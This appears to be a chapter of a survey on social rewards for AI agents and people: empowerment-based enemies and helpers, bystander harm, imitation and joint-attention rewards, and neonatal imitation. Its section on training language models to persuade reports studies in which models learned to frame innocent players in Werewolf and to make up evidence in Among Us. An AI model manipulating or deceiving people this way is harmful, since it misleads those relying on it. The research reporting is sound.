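A designer can also reward A for control over what happens to B, instead of control over B's choices. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, use a measure called *transfer empowerment*. It is the largest mutual information that A could create between its own next few actions and what B senses afterwards:

transfer empowerment = max I(A's next n actions ; B's sensor state n steps later)

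The maximum is over all the ways A could choose its actions. If nothing A can do affects what B senses, the value is zero.

Guckelsberger and colleagues used this measure to control an enemy character in a simple dungeon game. The character doesn't learn. At each turn, the program works out from the rules of the game which action gives the highest value of

0.5 × own empowerment − 0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.1 × transfer empowerment

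looking three steps ahead. Jaques and colleagues summarize the result by saying that agents with transfer empowerment simply tend to stay near the player. That is a fair description of the third term in an empty room, where A has to be close to B to affect what B senses. But in another level the character could fire distant turrets by stepping on triggers, and there transfer empowerment was highest on and around the triggers that could hit the player. The term rewards A for being in a position to affect B, and being close is often just the easiest way to do that.

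Whether A is friend or foe depends on the sign of the second term, the player's empowerment, not on transfer empowerment. The same researchers had earlier made companion characters by maximizing the player's empowerment, and here they made enemies by minimizing it. One enemy pushed the player into lava and blocked the way out, although it had learned nothing about lava in advance.

When the researchers also let this enemy heal the player, it still pushed the player into the lava, then healed it whenever it was close to death. By then the player was too weak to escape. Guckelsberger and colleagues explain that the enemy kept the player alive to keep control over it. When they reduced the weight on the enemy's own empowerment, the enemy let the player die. So valuing control gives an agent some reason to keep others alive, but not to keep them healthy.

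### Whose control counts?

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, the designer chooses whether each agent acts to increase its own control over its future or another agent's control over that other agent's future.

In one experiment, an elastic tendon links the tips of two pendulums, each with its own motor. When both agents maximize their own control and one motor is much stronger, the stronger pendulum tends to swing upright and hold the other down. With similar motors, both can get upright, but each usually has less control than a dominant pendulum would. When the right-hand agent works to increase the left-hand agent's control instead, the left pendulum gets upright in many cases where it could not have alone.

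The second experiment uses a simulated flock whose members tend to align with their neighbours. An agent in a fully aligned flock has little control over its own heading. When each of 125 agents maximized that control, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In another run, 99 agents maximized a single leader's control over its heading. They aligned with each other while the leader moved against them, giving up control over their own headings to increase the leader's.

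A can try to help B without knowing what B wants by maximizing B's control over its own future, but this may harm other agents. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to maximize the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

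Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of assistant on 100 layouts each. When the assistants maximized the user's empowerment, the bystander lost control in 27 to 56 percent of layouts, depending on the kind of assistant. When they inferred the user's goal and worked towards it, the bystander lost control in 49 to 96 percent. Assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time caused losses in 96 percent of layouts when they pursued the inferred goal, but in 27 percent when they maximized the user's empowerment. They suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise to be removed, while the empowerment-maximizing assistant already allowed for a bystander moving at random.

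Some of the harm came from neglect. In one layout the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant leaves it there because the user never needs to go to that corner. Jaques and colleagues' influence agents faced a similar choice and usually opened the box. A reward that doesn't depend on whether others benefit can therefore lead an agent to treat a bystander better than a reward for helping one particular person does.

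Yang and colleagues also tried maximizing the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward.

### Training language models to persuade

The social deduction games that Zhang and colleagues used to train language models don't meet most of the conditions of the free-listener reply. Some players profit from deceiving others, and the trained player talks to models whose weights are fixed, so training never teaches them to distrust it.

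The study separates *social reading* from *social influence*. For social reading, a player privately states its beliefs about the others' hidden roles, and its reward depends on how accurate those beliefs are. For social influence, the reward depends on whether the other players' later actions move towards the outcome the player intends. In Werewolf, a player on the good side gets this reward for turning votes against a wolf, while a player on the wolves' side gets it for turning suspicion on the innocent. The same kind of reward therefore trains a player to expose a culprit or to frame someone, depending on its role.

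One experiment trained models only to manipulate. Each model played the Minion in One Night Werewolf, a role that knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf escapes. The model picked an innocent player and earned reward when the others voted for that player instead of the Werewolf. Over training, votes for the chosen player rose by 28.7 percent for DeepSeek-7B and 11.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 2.1 to 5.8 percent for three other models. The Werewolf's team also won more often, by 48.0 percent with DeepSeek-7B.

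Influence was easier to train in Avalon, where players approve or reject a proposed team. The other players voted before and after hearing the trained model's message, so the program recorded both outcomes instead of estimating one. The share of votes that matched the model's intended outcome rose by 10.6 to 21.3 percent across five models.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what influence does without good judgement. They did no training here, but prompted models on the good side in Werewolf to work out hidden roles, to plan how to influence others, or to do both. The table gives the good side's win rate:

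| Model | Neither | Reading only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

Planning for influence helped four of the models to varying degrees, but it nearly halved Qwen3-4B's win rate. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to persuasive players who suspect the wrong person and lead everyone else astray, which means even a player with good intentions can do harm.

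The researchers then trained whole teams with both rewards, plus smaller rewards for useful events in the game and penalties for rule-breaking. In nine-player Werewolf, the good side's win rate rose from about 10 percent to at least 95 percent. The trained team also won 72 to 96 percent of games against wolves played by nine different models. Every trained team received both rewards, so these results don't show how much the influence reward contributed. Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding persuasion without checking its accuracy and purpose risks "effective but misaligned influence".

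### Rewarding only good influence

The simplest modification is to reward A only for influencing B through messages. This prevents A from earning the reward by shoving or blocking B, and the designer doesn't need to know what is good for B. It works as long as B can learn to ignore A without losing much and A gains nothing by deceiving or threatening B.

A designer can also reward only messages that bring listeners closer to the truth. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a version of the game Among Us, where crewmates try to identify an imposter. After each message, the speaker's reward is the change in the total probability the crewmates give to the real imposter. If three crewmates each start at 0.25 and move to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25, the speaker earns 0.40.

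Combining the reward for speaking with ordinary task reward and training in how to interpret messages doubled the crewmates' win rate over task reward alone, though the speaking reward added relatively little of that gain. It also didn't make the speakers honest, and crewmates often made up evidence against the real imposter, because a convincing lie can lead listeners to a true conclusion. Sarkar and colleagues trained the imposters with the sign of the speaking reward reversed, and the imposters learned to accuse crewmates in return. The method also needs someone who knows the truth during training, which is easy to arrange in a game but often impossible elsewhere.

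The most direct answer is to reward influence only when B benefits. As a step in this direction, Jaques and colleagues suggest that A could simulate how its actions affect B's *value function*, which is B's estimate of its own future reward. They call this a form of "empathy". Suppose B can expect 4 apples if A threatens it and 8 if A doesn't. If A threatens B a quarter of the time, B's average is 7. A threat leaves B 3 apples below that average, so A would get no influence reward for it.

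But the result depends on what B's prospects are compared with. If A threatens three quarters of the time, B's average falls to 5, so leaving B alone appears to give it 3 apples. Leaving B alone is also now A's less common action, so it earns about 0.60 nats of influence. A would be rewarded for briefly lifting a threat that it usually makes. Comparing B's prospects with a fixed standard, such as the randomly acting assistant that Yang and colleagues used, would avoid this, but someone has to choose the standard.

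A would also need a good estimate of what B values. When B's goals are unknown, B's empowerment could stand in for them, assuming that more control is good for B and harms nobody else. With either measure, A works partly for B's welfare and needs the kind of information about B that the original influence reward did not require.

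## How can copying be made rewarding, and do people copy for its own sake?

An imitation reward leads agent A to adapt to agent B instead of getting B to adapt to A. Most AI systems that copy have no such reward, because their designers build copying into the training rule.

### Copying as a rule and copying as a reward

In *imitation learning*, a designer collects examples of what an expert did in various situations and trains a network to make those actions more probable in the same situations. If B turned left at the big tree in 90 of 100 examples, training pushes A towards turning left there 90 percent of the time. This happens even if there is a pit on the left, because the training rule depends only on how closely A matches B's actions.

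An imitation reward is only one term in A's reward function, so A will stop copying B if it has to give up too many apples to do so. A also has to find out by trial and error how to match B, whereas in imitation learning the examples include the actions to copy.

Nguyen (2024), in *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, points out that imitation learning needs more and better demonstrations as the number of tasks grows, and that human teachers run out of patience. A teacher may also be good at one task and poor at another. An agent rewarded for imitation can copy a bad teacher, but the other rewards it loses by doing so may eventually outweigh the reward for copying.

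### Matching a body seen from outside

Either way, A has to work out which of its own actions matches B's. Researchers call this the *correspondence problem*. Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2019), in *Social learning through associative processes*, illustrate it with an animal eating a fruit. The fruit looks much the same to the eater and to an onlooker, but only the eater feels its own jaw move and tastes something sweet. The onlooker just sees the eater's jaw move.

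Copying is easy to detect in grid games because every agent chooses from the same short list of actions, so a program can compare "B moved left" with "A moved left". It is harder to detect if a robot arm has different joints from its teacher's arm, because no movement is then exactly the same. Nguyen distinguishes *mimicry*, in which the learner reproduces the teacher's movement, from *emulation*, in which it reproduces the outcome with a movement of its own. A robot with a two-pronged gripper can't mimic the way a person picks up a cup, but it can emulate the person by getting the cup off the table.

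Before writing an imitation reward, a designer has to choose whether to compare movements, outcomes or something more abstract. The agent will copy only what the reward compares.

### Being as nice as your neighbour

Eccles and colleagues chose something abstract: how much an agent's recent actions had helped or harmed others. Each of their groups had one *innovator*, which earned only the game's own rewards, and one or more *imitators*, which also earned

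imitation reward = −(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)²

The highest possible value is zero, when the imitator and the innovator are equally nice. The imitator loses as much for being nicer than the innovator as for being nastier.

Their simplest game, Coins, has two players and coins in two colours. A player gains 1 for any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs the other player 2. In one version of the method, the researchers defined niceness by hand: each coin taken from the other player counts as −1, and older offences gradually fade. Suppose they fade by 10 percent per step, and the innovator took one of the imitator's coins three steps ago and another just now. Its niceness is −(0.9³ + 1) = −1.73. Before any rescaling, the imitator's reward is then:

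- −2.99 if it has taken none of the innovator's coins
- −0.53 if it takes one now, which brings its own niceness down to −1

The imitator therefore has a reason to retaliate. If the innovator behaves well for the next ten steps, its niceness recovers to −0.60, and an imitator that never retaliated loses only 0.36. Eccles and colleagues modelled this behaviour on tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that starts by cooperating and then repeats the other player's last move.

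In the other version, the imitator learns what counts as nice. A network estimates how much each of the innovator's actions raised or lowered the imitator's own future reward. The imitator then runs the same network on its own actions, as if the two had swapped places. This avoids the correspondence problem by assuming that both agents have the same actions, observations and payoffs, so it doesn't work in asymmetric games. In Coins, the researchers had to swap the colours in the innovator's observations. The network learned which actions were harmful, giving taking the wrong coin an average score of −0.35 and everything else a score close to zero.

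In Coins, both versions produced more cooperation than two selfish agents did. Neither matched an earlier planning method that prepares one cooperative and one hostile policy in advance and switches between them. In Cleanup and Harvest, one innovator and four imitators gathered more apples than five selfish agents. The Cleanup innovator periodically went to clean the river, and several imitators joined it. A selfish agent has a reason to clean if its followers will clean when it does and stop when it stops. When the researchers trained several copies of a trained innovator further, together and without imitators, the copies soon cleaned less and the group's reward fell.

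Eccles and colleagues also trained the imitator to keep its policy close to the innovator's, by penalizing the KL divergence between the two. They added this form of imitation learning, in the sense above, because the niceness estimates were unreliable for actions the innovator rarely took. With this penalty alone, the Cleanup groups did no better than selfish agents. An imitator trained this way picks up the innovator's habits over many episodes but doesn't respond to what the innovator has just done, so the innovator gains nothing by behaving well. With the niceness reward alone, the groups could cooperate, but less consistently from run to run than with both.

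These experiments show that a reward for matching can change how a whole group behaves. But the agents were matching favours and injuries, so the reward is closer to reciprocity than to a liking for doing what others do. The learned version also depends on the imitator's payoffs.

### Two agents standing still

Eccles and colleagues' imitators were also rewarded for apples, so they had a reason to move. Without a task reward, agents can end up standing still, as Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) point out in *Wanting to be Understood*. If A and B both stand still, the difference between them is zero, and no other behaviour can earn more. Two agents dancing in perfect step would earn just as much, but they would have to learn the dance, and every slip would reduce their reward, so standing still is much easier to find.

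Any innate reward for copying in humans would also have to avoid rewarding inactivity, since a baby lying still beside a sleeping parent is already imitating the parent perfectly. One way is to reward only active copying. Fernando and colleagues do this by giving agents one reward for repeating a pattern they have just observed and another for getting the other agent to repeat theirs.

### Copying whatever is easy to hear

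Copying might also come from a reward that has nothing to do with other agents. Triesch (2013), in *Imitation learning based on an intrinsic motivation mechanism for efficient coding*, suggests that infants could learn to speak like this:

1. An infant listens to its parents, and its auditory system gets better at encoding their speech, much as a compression program tuned to one kind of file can store such files in less space.
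2. The infant babbles and hears itself.
3. Its brain produces more reward when the sound is easy to encode.
4. Sounds that resemble the parents' speech are easier to encode, so the infant makes them more often.

The same process could explain how a young male zebra finch, which listens first and practises later, comes to sing much like its father.

Triesch took the idea from a model of eye movements. The model was rewarded for efficiently encoding the images from its two eyes. It learned to point both eyes at the same spot, because matching images are easier to encode together than different ones. The model worked on a real robot too. Psychologists have also found that people tend to feel more positive about things that are easy to process. But the extension to imitation is only a hypothesis, and Triesch gives no simulation or data for it.

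This reward is almost the opposite of curiosity about prediction errors, since it favours what the infant's brain already encodes well. It could also encourage the infant to do nothing, because silence is the easiest sound to encode. Triesch suggests judging ease of encoding relative to how much information the sound contains, or adding a reward for discovering new actions. Another suggestion is that the infant may simply want to communicate, but that brings back the kind of social motive the theory seemed not to need.

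An infant that babbled a lot before hearing much speech would tune its auditory system to its own noises and then find those noises rewarding. A period of listening before babbling would prevent this, as would a pause in auditory learning whenever the infant makes a sound.

Hearing makes the correspondence problem easier, because infants can compare their own sounds with an adult's. It doesn't remove the problem, because an infant's vocal tract differs from an adult's, so even a well-made vowel will sound different. This kind of comparison helps less with copying facial expressions, because infants can't see their own faces.

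If Triesch is right, children could learn to talk like their parents without any innate reward for copying. But a reward for easy encoding alone would make a child copy a radio as readily as a parent. Triesch notes that interaction with caregivers is critical for normal speech development, so something social probably contributes too.

### Choosing when and whom to copy

Nguyen's robots copy because it helps them improve. In a framework called *socially guided intrinsic motivation*, a robot repeatedly chooses what to work on and whether to practise alone or ask a teacher for a demonstration. It rates each option by

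interest = κ × recent progress

where κ reflects the cost of the option, such as how available a teacher is. Since κ multiplies progress, costlier options need a smaller value.

One of the robots learned to cast the float of a fishing rod to any chosen spot. Suppose each recent attempt has brought the float closer to the target by 1 cm after solo practice, 3 cm after copying teacher P and 0.5 cm after copying teacher Q. If κ is 1 for practice and 0.5 for either teacher, the ratings are 1, 1.5 and 0.25, so the robot asks P. Once P's demonstrations stop helping, P's rating falls to zero and the robot goes back to practising alone.

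In an experiment with a robot arm, the learner copied mostly at the start and practised alone later. It learned to ask for demonstrations of movements when a task was simple and for ways to split up the task when it was complex. The method still worked when the teacher kept repeating the same few demonstrations, whereas a robot that chose its strategies at random did worse with such a teacher.

The robot's curiosity rewards it for making progress, including with a teacher's help, but not for copying itself. It will therefore abandon a teacher who has nothing left to teach it, whereas an agent with an imitation reward would go on copying. This means that people who kept copying after they had stopped learning anything useful would be better evidence for an imitation reward than people who copy experts.

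### A nudge, an inference or a reward

In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020) tested what happens in people's minds when they copy a choice. Participants repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols and won or lost a point each time. Choosing the better symbol won a point 70 percent of the time in the first experiment (24 participants) and 60 percent of the time in the second (44 participants).

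Between their own choices, participants saw which symbol another player had picked, but not whether it had won. They came in pairs and believed they were watching each other, but a computer made the choices they saw. It picked the better symbol 80 percent of the time when imitating a skilled player and 20 percent when imitating an unskilled one. The researchers also analysed earlier data from 302 people who had watched the recorded choices of real players while the odds drifted.

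Najar and colleagues compared three explanations of copying, along with a baseline in which people ignore the other player:

- *A nudge.* Seeing the other player pick a symbol makes the learner more likely to pick it next time, but leaves the learner's stored value for the symbol alone.
- *An inference.* The learner keeps a separate record of what the other player seems to prefer and consults it when choosing.
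- *A pseudo-reward.* Seeing the other player pick a symbol raises its stored value, as if the learner had picked it and won a point.

For the pseudo-reward, the rule is

new value = old value + imitation rate × (1 − old value)

To see why a pseudo-reward outlasts a nudge, take two symbols, X and Y, which both start with a value of 0. The other player picks X. With an imitation rate of 0.3, the nudge moves the chance of choosing X from 50 percent to 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 65 percent. The pseudo-reward raises the value of X to 0.3. A standard formula turns values into choices:

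chance of X = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × (value of X − value of Y)))

This also gives 65 percent. (The 2 sets how strongly values affect choices, and I have picked it so that the two explanations start level.)

Now the learner chooses X and sees the result. A win moves the value of X 30 percent of the way towards 1, and a loss moves it 30 percent of the way towards −1:

| Chance of choosing X | Nudge | Pseudo-reward |
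|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the other player | 50% | 50% |
| First choice afterwards | 65% | 65% |
| Second choice, if X won | 65% | 73% |
| Second choice, if X lost | 35% | 46% |

The nudge no longer has any effect by the second choice, so the figures in its column depend only on the learner's own win or loss. The pseudo-reward still adds 8 to 11 points, because it has become part of the value that later results adjust.

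Najar and colleagues could test this because participants sometimes made several choices of their own in a row. The nudge models predicted that copying would drop between the first and second of these choices, which didn't match what participants did. A version that let successive demonstrations build up had the same problem.

The pseudo-reward model also fitted people's choices best overall when the other player was skilled. The researchers estimated that it described about 90 percent of participants in the first experiment and nearly all in the second. In the larger data set it described 53 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. When the other player was unskilled, the baseline fitted best.

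The evidence is stronger against a nudge than against an inference. A separate record of the other player's preferences also lasts, so the inference model predicted persistent copying too, but less accurately. Najar and colleagues suggest that people may build such a record when they need one, for instance when a researcher asks them to predict somebody's choices.

### Is the pseudo-reward a reward for copying?

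The learner receives the pseudo-reward when seeing a choice, not when copying one, so despite its name the pseudo-reward differs from an imitation reward. Najar and colleagues add that a task with single-step choices can't show whether people receive an extra reward or directly adjust their values or policy.

Rigoli (2025) raises a more basic objection in *On the origin of the reward function*. The participants knew that the symbols led to winnings, so when they saw somebody choose X, they may have concluded that X was a good way to win, without coming to like X for itself. The instructions encouraged this conclusion by making clear that a symbol had the same value for both players.

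In the first two experiments, participants also copied unskilled players less than skilled ones. In a refined model that fitted even better, the imitation rate rises when the other player picks the symbol the learner already thinks is best, and falls otherwise. Participants gave the other player's choices less weight than their own results, even when the other player chose better than they did. These results are what you'd expect if people use others as a source of information. They don't rule out an innate reward for copying that depends on trust, but they give no particular reason to believe in one.

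### Coming to want what others want

Rigoli focuses more on whether people adopt each other's goals. In *imitative incentive learning*, a person sees someone pursue something, infers that the other person wants it, and starts to want it too.

The best evidence comes from experiments with plastic discs. Children aged three to five did a task and received a disc for each correct answer. The discs didn't improve their performance, so the children presumably didn't care about them. They then watched other children receive discs, but couldn't see what those children did to get them. Afterwards, the children who had watched performed better when correct answers earned a disc. Rigoli argues that the discs had become valuable in themselves, since the children had never seen them lead to anything else.

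That seems too quick to me, because a child who sees an adult hand discs to other children might take them as a sign of approval, or expect to exchange them for something later. Rigoli applies a stricter test to other kinds of learning. In one experiment, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water, and the researchers then made the sugar water unpleasant by pairing it with sickness. The rats still pressed a lever to see the cue, which suggests that they valued the cue itself. An equivalent test here would be to convince children that the discs bring neither approval nor prizes, and see whether the children still work to get the discs.

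Other evidence is more ambiguous. In one study, reading about someone trying to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about it. As Rigoli says, the reading seems to have reminded them of a goal they already had. In another study, people chose on a partner's behalf between smaller payments now and larger ones later, and their own preferences then moved towards the partner's. But the partner had given them feedback on each choice, and the partner's approval may have acted as a reward.

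Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, extend the idea to whole societies. Earlier research found that people prefer to copy those who are similar to them, skilled or of high status, and Rigoli and Lennon conjecture that people also adopt the wants of those they prefer to copy. They suggest that a medieval French serf was more likely to imitate other serfs than nobles, who had higher status but seemed too different. They also think that this kind of learning slows changes in values when social conditions change. These proposals about history depend on the psychology being right.

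If imitative incentive learning exists, its innate part would differ from an imitation reward. An imitation reward makes a child want to do what others are doing, whereas imitative incentive learning would make the child want the disc. The child could go on wanting it when alone, or try to get it in a way nobody has demonstrated. To build this into an agent, a designer would need a rule that gives value to whatever other agents seem to be pursuing, and the agent would have to recognize goals from behaviour.

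### Do newborns imitate?

Newborns have had very little time to learn, so if they imitate, the ability is probably innate. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that human newborns copied facial and hand gestures. According to the review *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains*, such findings led to the popular idea of a hardwired imitation module. A newborn has never seen its own face, so the module would have to solve at least part of the correspondence problem from birth.

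The evidence that newborns imitate has always been patchy. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* summarizes a review by Elizabeth Ray and Cecilia Heyes that covered 37 experiments and 17 gestures. Only sticking out the tongue gave reliably positive results. Even that may not be imitation, because babies may also stick out their tongues when they are excited, and a face with its tongue out excites them. Vincini, Jhang and colleagues (2017), in *Neonatal Imitation*, weigh this explanation against theories that newborns match what they see, and conclude that researchers have not settled whether newborns imitate at all.

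To tell imitation from excitement, experimenters have to show babies many different gestures. A baby that sticks out its tongue more at a tongue than at a still face might be imitating, but it probably isn't if it does so just as often at an opening hand. Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, showed infants 11 different gestures at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. The infants' behavior was independent of what they saw. The researchers could reproduce earlier positive results by using fewer controls, but the effects vanished when they added the rest.

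Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, reanalysed the data and argued that the infants had imitated tongue protrusion after all. *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) argued that this analysis used lenient statistical criteria and was devised after the fact. It also reported that infants' imitation scores didn't predict their later social behaviour, though they might be expected to if imitation were the foundation of social understanding.

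Other researchers still find positive results. For *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* (2019), Nagy, Pilling and colleagues filmed 42 babies no more than three days old and analysed their movements frame by frame. They report that the babies imitated finger gestures and a head tilt as well as tongue protrusion.

*Does neonatal imitation exist?* (Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, 2021) combined 336 results from 26 articles and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.96. That effect would be substantial if it were real. But some studies found a large effect and others found nothing, and none of the 13 differences in method that the researchers checked could explain why, which makes the average hard to trust.

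Even if we knew whether newborns copy, we would learn little about whether copying is rewarding. Newborns could copy automatically, like a reflex, without any reward. And if they don't copy, an innate reward for copying might still begin to work months later, once infants have learned which of their own movements match the ones they see. A more direct test would be whether infants make an effort to get opportunities to copy.

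### Learning to imitate by association

In *Imitation*, a commentary on Oostenbroek and colleagues' study, Heyes (2016) concludes that humans learn to imitate rather than being born able to. On an associative account, people learn to link seeing an action with performing it, one action at a time. For example, when a parent smiles back at a smiling baby, the baby sees a smile while making one. After enough repetitions, seeing a smile can prompt the baby to smile.

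Lind and colleagues drew on Heyes's work to simulate how ordinary trial and error could produce copying. Their learner sees another animal perform one of two behaviours and gets a reward if it responds with the same one. After each reward, the value the learner gives to that response to that sight moves a tenth of the way towards the value of the reward. The learner ends up copying both behaviours reliably, without any general idea of imitation. In nature the reward could be food. A pigeon that pecks the ground when others are pecking will often find something to eat.

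This kind of learning has limits. The learner has to learn to copy each behaviour separately, performs it only while it can see somebody else doing it, and can't immediately copy an unfamiliar sequence. The model also predicts, surprisingly, that animals with fewer behaviours should learn to imitate more easily, because they have fewer responses to try.

The simulation shows that copying doesn't need its own innate reward, much as simulated agents can learn to follow experts for task reward alone. But copying still needs some reward, and food doesn't explain why anyone would copy an arbitrary gesture. Lind and colleagues suggest that company can be the reward, since an animal may repeat whatever keeps it close to others or gets them to interact with it. They also assume that genes make animals pay special attention to one another. A child could then become a keen imitator because it enjoys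 its parents' company and attention, and copying them is a good way to get more of both.

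## How can attending to others be made rewarding?

If children copy their parents partly to get attention, then attention must be rewarding in some way. A designer who wants to build in such a reward has to decide what exactly should earn it. Suppose agent B is looking at a tree full of ripe apples. Agent A could earn reward for:

- watching B
- looking where B looks, in this case at the tree
- looking at the tree together with B, while each is aware that the other is looking too

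Psychologists use the term "joint attention" for both of the last two. *Who Leads and Who Follows* (Perapoch Amadó, 2025) contrasts researchers who define it as looking where someone else is looking with those who also require both people to know that they are attending together. *The challenges of joint attention* (Kaplan and Hafner, 2006) takes the stricter view. It describes a robot that has learned by reinforcement that following another robot's gaze often leads to something interesting, but doesn't count this as joint attention because the other robot takes no notice of its follower.

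### Comparing attention maps

Lee and colleagues reward agents for attending to the same places at the same time, whether or not either agent knows what the other is attending to.

In their agents, attention is a set of weights over the squares of the grid. At each step, the agent's memory of the game produces four queries, and the network compares each query with the contents of every square. Squares that match well get large weights, and the weights for each query add up to one. The rest of the network receives only the weighted total, so a square with a weight near zero hardly affects the agent's next move. The agent's attention map is the average of the four sets of weights.

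The program then measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the agents' maps:

joint-attention reward = −(sum of JSD over all pairs of agents)

Every agent receives the same number. Here is an example with two agents and three locations:

| | Stag | Berries | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's map | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B's map | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Halfway mixture | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

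With natural logarithms, the KL divergence from the mixture is 0.237 for A's map and 0.208 for B's. The JSD is the average of these, 0.223. The formula counts each pair twice, as A with B and as B with A, so each agent gets a reward of −0.446. If B shifts its attention to the stag, with weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the JSD falls to 0.010 and the reward rises to −0.020.

The weight on this reward rises from 0 to 0.01 over the first 200,000 training steps. At full weight, the mismatch in the table lowers each agent's reward by 0.0045 points per step. Two maps with no overlap would lower it by only 0.014, so an agent would take about 72 such steps to lose one point. Such a small reward probably matters because the agents get it at every step, long before they have caught a stag.

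Two agents can also get the maximum reward, zero, by staring at the same wall, just as two imitators can get it by standing still. Only the task reward gives them a reason to look at anything useful.

### Stags, coins and experts

Lee and colleagues tested the reward in three coordination games. In Meetup, three agents have to gather at the same landmark. In ColorGather, agents have to settle on one colour of coin and collect it. In StagHunt, a berry is worth 1 point to the agent that picks it. A stag is worth 5 points to both agents, but one agent has to stand next to the stag while the other catches it.

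The researchers compared agents that had the joint-attention reward with three other kinds: agents with the same attention network but no such reward, agents with neither, and agents trained with MADDPG, a standard method in which a shared "critic" receives every agent's actions during training. They trained five sets of agents with each method and reported the results as learning curves rather than tables of scores.

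In StagHunt, only the agents with the joint-attention reward learned to hunt, while the others just picked berries. The reward also clearly helped in Meetup. In ColorGather it gave no benefit beyond the attention network, because there was no penalty for picking up the wrong coin and agents could do well by attending to whatever was nearest.

The attention network outperformed MADDPG even without the social reward, so much of the improvement over older methods came from the network. The comparison with MADDPG is also somewhat unfair, because Lee and colleagues tuned their own method, including the weight of the reward, but ran MADDPG with its default settings. Comparing the network with and without the reward is more informative.

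They also tested the best agents from each method in altered levels. The agents with the joint-attention reward did much better than the rest when the grid had no berries, since only they could hunt. When there were no stags, they did worse than agents that had always ignored stags.

To test learning from experts, the researchers put two novices on a grid with one trained expert. Each agent had to complete six steps in a fixed order, starting with fetching a key for a door, later opening a box, and finally reaching a goal. The task didn't require cooperation. Novices with the attention network learned faster beside the expert than alone, and the joint-attention reward sped up their learning further.

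This reward might not have worked, because an expert and a novice can need to attend to different things. The expert may already be opening the box when the novice still needs the key. The reward also pulls each novice's attention towards the other novice's, even though neither knows more than the other. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents could instead match the median attention map, or the one agent whose attention is closest to their own.

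The joint-attention reward may also have helped in Meetup and StagHunt by working partly as a reward for being close, since both games require agents to gather in one place. The learning algorithm strengthens moves that led to reward, and shifting attention isn't one of the moves, so the reward can change an agent's attention map only indirectly. But an agent can make the maps match by moving. In ColorGather, agents attended mainly to the area around themselves. If agents do this in other games too, two agents that stand together will have similar maps. The experiments didn't include a comparison group with a simple reward for proximity, which would have tested this explanation.

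### Playing with strangers

The agents in these experiments always played with partners they had trained with. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) point out that such partners can develop private habits. The agents might learn to look at a meaningless corner of the grid before starting a hunt, which would earn the joint-attention reward but mean nothing to a new partner.

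In their Card Alignment Game, two players see five cards, have seven steps to deliberate, and then privately pick one each. They score 1 if they pick the same card and 0 otherwise. One pair may learn to always pick green and another to always pick purple, so a player from the first pair would score 0 with a player from the second. Agents trained with Lee and colleagues' reward scored perfectly with their own partners but no better than chance (0.2) with strangers. Changing the weight of the reward made no difference.

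Benintendi and colleagues' method, MATE, makes three changes:

1. Each agent sees its partner's attention map from the previous step as part of its own view. With the older reward, the program used the maps to calculate a number but never showed them to the agents.
2. During training, the game shuffles the colours and positions of the cards separately for each player, so that a rule like "always pick green" is useless. This technique is called *other-play*.
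3. An auxiliary loss trains each agent to attend to the objects that its partner is attending to now or will attend to soon. A detector tells the program which parts of the image are relevant objects, so looking at the same blank wall no longer counts.

The auxiliary loss gives more weight to objects that the partner will attend to sooner. Suppose the partner looks at card 2 now and card 4 two steps later, and each step of delay multiplies the weight by 0.9. The cards get weights of 1 and 0.81, which become target shares of 55 and 45 percent. Training then pushes the agent's attention towards those shares. The agent gets no reward for matching its partner, so MATE is not a social reward in the sense used here.

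The table compares MATE with ordinary training, in which agents learn only from task reward. In the foraging game, two agents have to load each apple together. In the kitchen game, only one of the two cooks knows the recipe.

| Game | Ordinary, own partner | Ordinary, stranger | MATE, own partner | MATE, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.872 | 0.823 |
| Foraging | 0.356 | 0.229 | 0.460 | 0.446 |
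| Kitchen | 167.6 | 104.2 | 143.3 | 132.2 |

MATE agents do almost as well with strangers as with their own partners, although in two of the games they do worse with their own partners than ordinary agents do. In the card game, all three changes were necessary. Without other-play, agents fell back on private habits, and removing either of the other two changes reduced their scores to chance even with their own partners.

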